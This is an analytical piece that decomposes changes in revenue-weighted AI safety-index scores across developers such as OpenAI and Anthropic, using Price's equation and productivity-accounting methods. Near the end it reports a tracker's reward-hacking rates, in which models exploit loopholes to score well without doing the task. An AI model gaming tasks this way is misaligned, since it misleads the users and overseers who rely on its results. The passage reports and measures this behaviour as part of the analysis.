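$$\Delta\bar z = \sum_d s_d\,\Delta Z_d + \sum_d \Delta s_d\,(Z_d-\bar z) + \sum_d \Delta s_d\,\Delta Z_d + \text{entry} - \text{exit}$$

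The sums cover developers that are present throughout. The first sum is the change inside developers, weighted by their starting shares. The second sum measures the effect of shifts in share, and it equals Price's between-developer component if no developer enters or leaves. The last sum is the cross term, which is positive if the developers that gain share are also the ones whose trait rises. Price weights each developer's change by its growth, so his within-developer component includes the cross term.

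Each entrant contributes its final share times the difference between its trait and the old average. In the 80/20 market, the entrant with no coverage contributes 0.2 × (0 − 0.5), or −10 percentage points. Developers that leave contribute the same kind of term, but with their starting share.

Foster and co-authors applied the formula to American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987. About half of the growth in productivity came from improvement within plants, weighted by their starting shares, about a third from the cross term, and about a quarter from new plants replacing old ones. Shifts in share alone reduced growth slightly. Price's partition combines the first two components, so its within-plant component would be more than four-fifths of the total. When they measured productivity as output per hour and weighted plants by hours, the cross term became negative. Measurement error can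 cause this, because a plant that overstates its hours looks both larger and less productive than it is.

Entry and exit can also account for most of the change. In a later study of American retailing in the 1990s, the same economists found that nearly all of the growth in labor productivity came from new stores replacing much less productive ones.

Other economists have used Price's equation itself. Stan Metcalfe's *Evolutionary Economics and Creative Destruction* (1998) shows that when firms grow in proportion to their cost advantage, the industry's average cost falls at a rate proportional to the variance of costs across firms. *The Signs of Change in Economic Evolution* (Andersen and Holm, 2014) uses the equation to show that selection can widen or narrow the differences between firms without moving the average. Holm has extended the method to two levels, with firms inside industries.

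The closest precedent for AI safety is research on pollution, which also harms people outside the firm. In *Cleaner firms or cleaner products?*, Barrows and Ollivier (2018) studied emissions from Indian manufacturers with data on individual products. They separated the effects of shifts between firms, shifts between products within a firm, and changes in how a firm makes a given product. These correspond to the between-developer component, within-developer selection, and revision, respectively. Barrows and Ollivier found that product mix matters, which they could not have identified with data on whole firms alone. A firm's emissions per unit of output can therefore fall even if it makes every product as before.

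### OpenAI and Anthropic

Nobody appears to have published such a partition for AI developers, but existing safety scores and revenue figures allow a rough one for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent companies. The safety scores come from the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. A panel of experts grades each company in six domains, and the institute converts the grades to numbers (an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0) and averages them into an overall score. OpenAI scored 2.31 and Anthropic 2.67 in the December 2025 edition, and they scored 2.28 and 2.66 in the July 2026 edition.

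For size, the calculation uses annualized revenue, which projects a recent period's revenue over a full year. OpenAI's starting figure was over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and Anthropic's was the $9 billion already mentioned. OpenAI had passed $40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

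| | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Revenue, end of 2025 | Revenue, mid-2026 | Share at start | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | $20B | $40B | 69% | 38% |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | $9B | $65B | 31% | 62% |

The revenue-weighted average score rises from 2.422 to 2.515, a gain of 0.094. Anthropic's share rose by 30.9 percentage points and its score began 0.36 points ahead, so the between-developer component is 0.309 × 0.36 = +0.111. The within-developer component weights each company's change in score by its final share, so it is 0.38 × (−0.03) + 0.62 × (−0.01) = −0.018. The formula of Foster and his co-authors splits the within-developer component into −0.024 at starting shares and a cross term of +0.006, which is positive because Anthropic gained share and its score fell less.

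Both companies' scores fell slightly while a larger share of the dollars went to the higher-scoring one. This is the pattern in the 80/20 example, but the gain is small, about a third of the step from a C to a C+. The calculation doesn't show why Anthropic grew, which probably had more to do with coding than with safety. Since each company has only one overall score, the −0.018 combines selection within the companies and revision.

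### Domain by domain

An index can hide opposite movements, and the letter grades for each domain show several. The partition below uses the same revenue shares.

| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | 0 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Current harms | C− to C | C+ to B− | +0.19 | +0.36 | +0.55 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to C+ | C+ to B− | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
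| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Governance and accountability | C+ to C | B− to B | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.19 |
| Information sharing | B to B− | A− to B+ | +0.22 | −0.36 | −0.15 |

Letter grades are rounded, so the averages of these columns (+0.087 between and −0.013 within) differ a little from the components of the overall score.

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including trials with human participants and access for outside testers before release. These take time and money, so this domain nearly fits the definition of a costly safety practice. The two companies started with the same grade, so Anthropic's growth could not raise the average, and both then fell by 0.7 points. The largest contribution from growth comes from information sharing, which covers practices such as publishing system prompts and signing voluntary codes. This openness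 may help outsiders spot problems, but much of it takes little time or money and doesn't reduce risk directly.

Someone who cared mainly about testing would therefore report a large fall that growth did not offset. The overall score suggests the opposite because it averages testing with five other domains.

### Later revenue and other measures of growth

The revenue figures have changed since the summer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure from its own filing. For OpenAI, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September, citing unnamed sources, but The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives $50 billion for both September and the end of November.

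Booked revenue, the amount a company records for a period that has ended, requires no projection. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI earned $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

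The table keeps the two companies' index scores fixed and changes only the weights.

| Measure of size | Anthropic's share | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, mid-2026 ($40B and $65B) | 31% to 62% | +0.111 | −0.018 | +0.094 |
| Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 ($50B and $81B) | 31% to 62% | +0.111 | −0.018 | +0.093 |
| The same, with $70B for OpenAI | 31% to 54% | +0.081 | −0.019 | +0.062 |
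| Booked revenue, 2025 and third quarter of 2026 | 25% to 63% | +0.136 | −0.017 | +0.119 |
| Tokens, if OpenAI's prices had halved | 31% to 45% | +0.050 | −0.021 | +0.029 |
| Businesses paying, April to October 2026 | 49% to 52% | +0.011 | −0.020 | −0.008 |

The autumn figures hardly change the result because both companies grew by about a quarter after the summer. The total stays positive even with the superseded report of nearly $70 billion, so its sign is fairly robust across revenue measures.

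But the shift between the companies may already have stopped. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third, and Anthropic's by around 47%. Given those rates, Anthropic had about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue in both quarters. The between-developer component was therefore close to zero over the summer, and the whole gain came from the first half of the year.

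The result for tokens assumes that OpenAI's average token price stayed constant relative to Anthropic's. The Straits Times describes OpenAI's price cuts as aggressive but doesn't give an average. If OpenAI's average price had halved while Anthropic's stayed the same, OpenAI's usage would have quadrupled as its revenue doubled, and the between-developer component would be less than half as large. The component would be negative if OpenAI's average price had fallen by more than 72% relative to Anthropic's.

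Ramp's count of paying businesses gives a negative total. Ramp changed its method, so the count covers a later period than the scores and leaves out Anthropic's rapid growth in the winter. It also counts a company that spends $50 a month the same as one that spends millions.

Counting people could give another very different answer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. For the average score per user to hold steady, Claude would have had to gain about eight percentage points of the two companies' combined users, or about 100 million people if it started from almost none. Matching the +0.111 from revenue would have taken more than 500 million. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay by the token, so its share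 of people is probably far below its share of revenue. A regulator worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm would want to count people, while one worried about autonomous agents might prefer to count tokens.

### Eight developers

The two companies with good revenue data also have the highest scores. The table also includes July 2025 scores for seven of the eight developers, from an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

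| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
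| Alibaba Cloud | not scored | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

Seven of the eight scores fell between December and July. The unweighted mean of all eight dropped from 1.56 to 1.39, and the variance rose from 0.41 to 0.59. The top three lost 0.04 points on average and the other five lost 0.24, so the gap between the two groups widened.

An unweighted mean counts every developer equally at both dates, so growth can't affect it. It fell because the scores fell, while the revenue-weighted mean of OpenAI and Anthropic rose because revenue shifted toward the one with the higher score. The greater variance in scores means that selection between developers could have a larger effect in future, if it reflects a real difference in their practices.

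A partition for all eight companies would need their AI revenue or usage, which is hard to isolate for companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba because they sell so much else. Google matters most because of its size. If Google had accounted for a third of the combined AI business of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at both dates, the between-developer component would fall to +0.074 and the within-developer component to −0.035. The total would be +0.039, less than half the total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

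### Errors in the scores

Anthropic's fall of 0.01 is far too small to interpret. If five reviewers grade each domain, the overall score is an average of 30 grades, and it changes by 0.01 when one reviewer moves one domain from a B to a B−. Between the two editions, two of the eight December reviewers also left the panel and one new reviewer joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much reviewers disagree.

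Errors of this kind affect both components at once. If the December panel had overrated Anthropic by 0.10, Anthropic's true starting score would be 2.57. The between-developer component would drop to +0.080, and the within-developer component would rise from −0.018 to +0.044. The between-developer component is more reliable because it depends on the gap between the companies. Anthropic led by 0.54 in July 2025, 0.36 in December and 0.38 a year after the first measurement.

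The lower-ranked developers' scores changed more than their practices plausibly did. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. In December, the institute began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, which may have helped raise DeepSeek's score. But the reviewers still had that explanation in July 2026, so it can't account for the fall.

The index also partly measures how much a company discloses. The institute concedes that it can be hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it can't verify the companies' claims. Meta didn't answer the institute's survey for the December edition but did for the July one, and was the only company whose score rose. xAI did the reverse, and its score nearly halved. Answering the survey is one of the indicators and also gives reviewers evidence about other practices, so a company that stops answering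 can lose points even if it tests its models exactly as before.

The July 2026 edition also kept December's 35 indicators and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Both new indicators are in the current harms domain, where OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades rose, so their grades in that domain aren't directly comparable between the two editions.

The French developer Mistral appears only in the July 2026 edition, with a score of 0.33. Including it lowers the unweighted mean from 1.39 to 1.27. The entry term does not apply to Mistral, because it had been selling models for years and was new only to the index, so its December score should be treated as missing data. Including Mistral would barely change a revenue-weighted mean unless its revenue was much larger than its rivals' figures suggest.

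### Errors in the revenue

Anthropic's figures are better documented than OpenAI's. On 2 November, ahead of selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator. American rules require such a filing to include audited annual accounts, although figures for part of a year are often unaudited. According to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, the company's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its annualized revenue at the end of 2025, $9 billion, was about twice the year's booked revenue because sales were rising so fast. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from people who have seen what it tells investors.

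The companies also count revenue differently. Both sell models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts these sales as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of its cloud sales. This inflates Anthropic's weight, but a constant difference has little effect on the estimate. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at both dates would not count under OpenAI's method, its share would rise from 26% to 57%, and the between-developer component would be +0.108 instead of +0.111. The error would be larger if the proportion sold through cloud companies had changed a lot during those months.

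A few customers could change the between-developer component. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five had moved their spending to OpenAI, it would have been +0.055, half the actual figure.

Two companies are too few to show a relationship. If safety and growth were unrelated, the safer of two companies would still grow faster half of the time. Eight companies would be better, but the rank correlation between safety and growth would still have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Repeating the comparison every six months adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same company may lead each time with the same popular product.

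### Transparency as another trait

A second index, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), allows a rough check. It scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their data, models and effects. The mean score was 41 in 2025, 17 points lower than the year before.

The four companies scored for the first time account for about nine of the 17 points of the fall. They received 32, 26, 14 and 14 points, and the overall mean implies that the other nine companies averaged about 50. Like Mistral, the four were already in the market when the index first scored them. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed the same information could lose points.

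OpenAI fell 14 points and Anthropic fell fewer than 10. Weighted by their revenue at the end of 2025, the within-developer component for the two is between −10 and −13 points. Anthropic then had 31% of their combined revenue, so its share could have grown by at most 31 percentage points. That growth could have offset the loss only if Anthropic had started more than 30 points ahead of OpenAI.

The overall safety scores gave a within-developer component near zero and a positive total. Transparency scores give a large negative within-developer component, though stricter indicators exaggerate it. The two measures aren't independent, because the safety index also gives credit for disclosure. Transparency rankings are also less stable. Of the six companies that Stanford CRFM scored in all three editions of its transparency index, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the top two in 2023 and the bottom two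 in 2025. If rankings change this much every couple of years, the more transparent developers can't consistently be the ones that grow faster.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report on themselves also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. Anthropic was one of the companies that stopped doing so, so the researchers gathered its information themselves and may have missed things the company would have pointed out.

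### The data that would identify each component

Better estimates would need records at several levels, and each kind of record identifies a different part of the equation.

| Data | What they identify |
|---|---|
| Safety scores and usage for each developer at two or more dates | The between-developer component and the whole within-developer component |
| Safety scores and usage for each model or product | Selection within developers, and revision of products that stay in use |
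| Computing power and staff for each internal project | Selection within developers among projects without customers |
| Dates of entry, exit and mergers, with the size and score of each company | The entry and exit terms |

Scores for individual models are becoming easier to get. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If the same gap had existed in the first half of 2026, the shift in revenue toward Anthropic would have lowered the average rate of honest completion by about one percentage point. The sign of the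 between-developer component therefore depends on the choice of trait as well as the measure of growth.

A tracker like this becomes much more useful if its operators retest old models. The weights of a released model usually stay fixed, so if its score changes on the same test, the likely causes are changes to the filters and instructions around it, or chance. Repeating each test several times would show how much is chance. When the operators change a benchmark, they should run both versions on the same models at least once. Otherwise a stricter test looks like a decline in safety, as it may in the transparency index.

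Usage data is the larger gap, because developers publish little about how much work each model does. An analyst can still calculate selection within a developer without usage totals, using the models' safety scores and each model's percentage of the developer's usage at the start and end of a period. Combining the results across developers requires only their market shares. A developer could release these percentages without revealing its sales. It would also have to say which models replaced which, so that analysts could tell selection from revision.

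Internal projects have no customers, so their growth has to be measured in computing power or staff. Measuring it matters because some of the riskiest work, such as using AI agents to build the next model, happens before anything is on sale. A developer that moved computing power from closely monitored projects to loosely monitored ones would become less careful, and no public benchmark could detect the change.

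Outside assessors might see such records. In September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which an external party assesses their safety practices and reports to a board committee. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out that the accord doesn't appear to go much further than the companies' earlier promises. Still, an assessor with access to the allocation records could calculate selection and revision inside a company and publish only those two numbers. If several assessors used the same trait, dates and measure of growth, anyone could combine their results with market shares to complete the partition.

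Measuring entry and exit requires a register of developers that doesn't depend on which companies an index includes. It should list every developer above a certain size, with its score in its first and last periods, and record mergers as transfers of products. Small developers can matter even when their revenue looks negligible, because an average can change almost entirely through entry and exit, as it has in retailing. A new developer can also grow quickly, as Anthropic did when its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion two years later.
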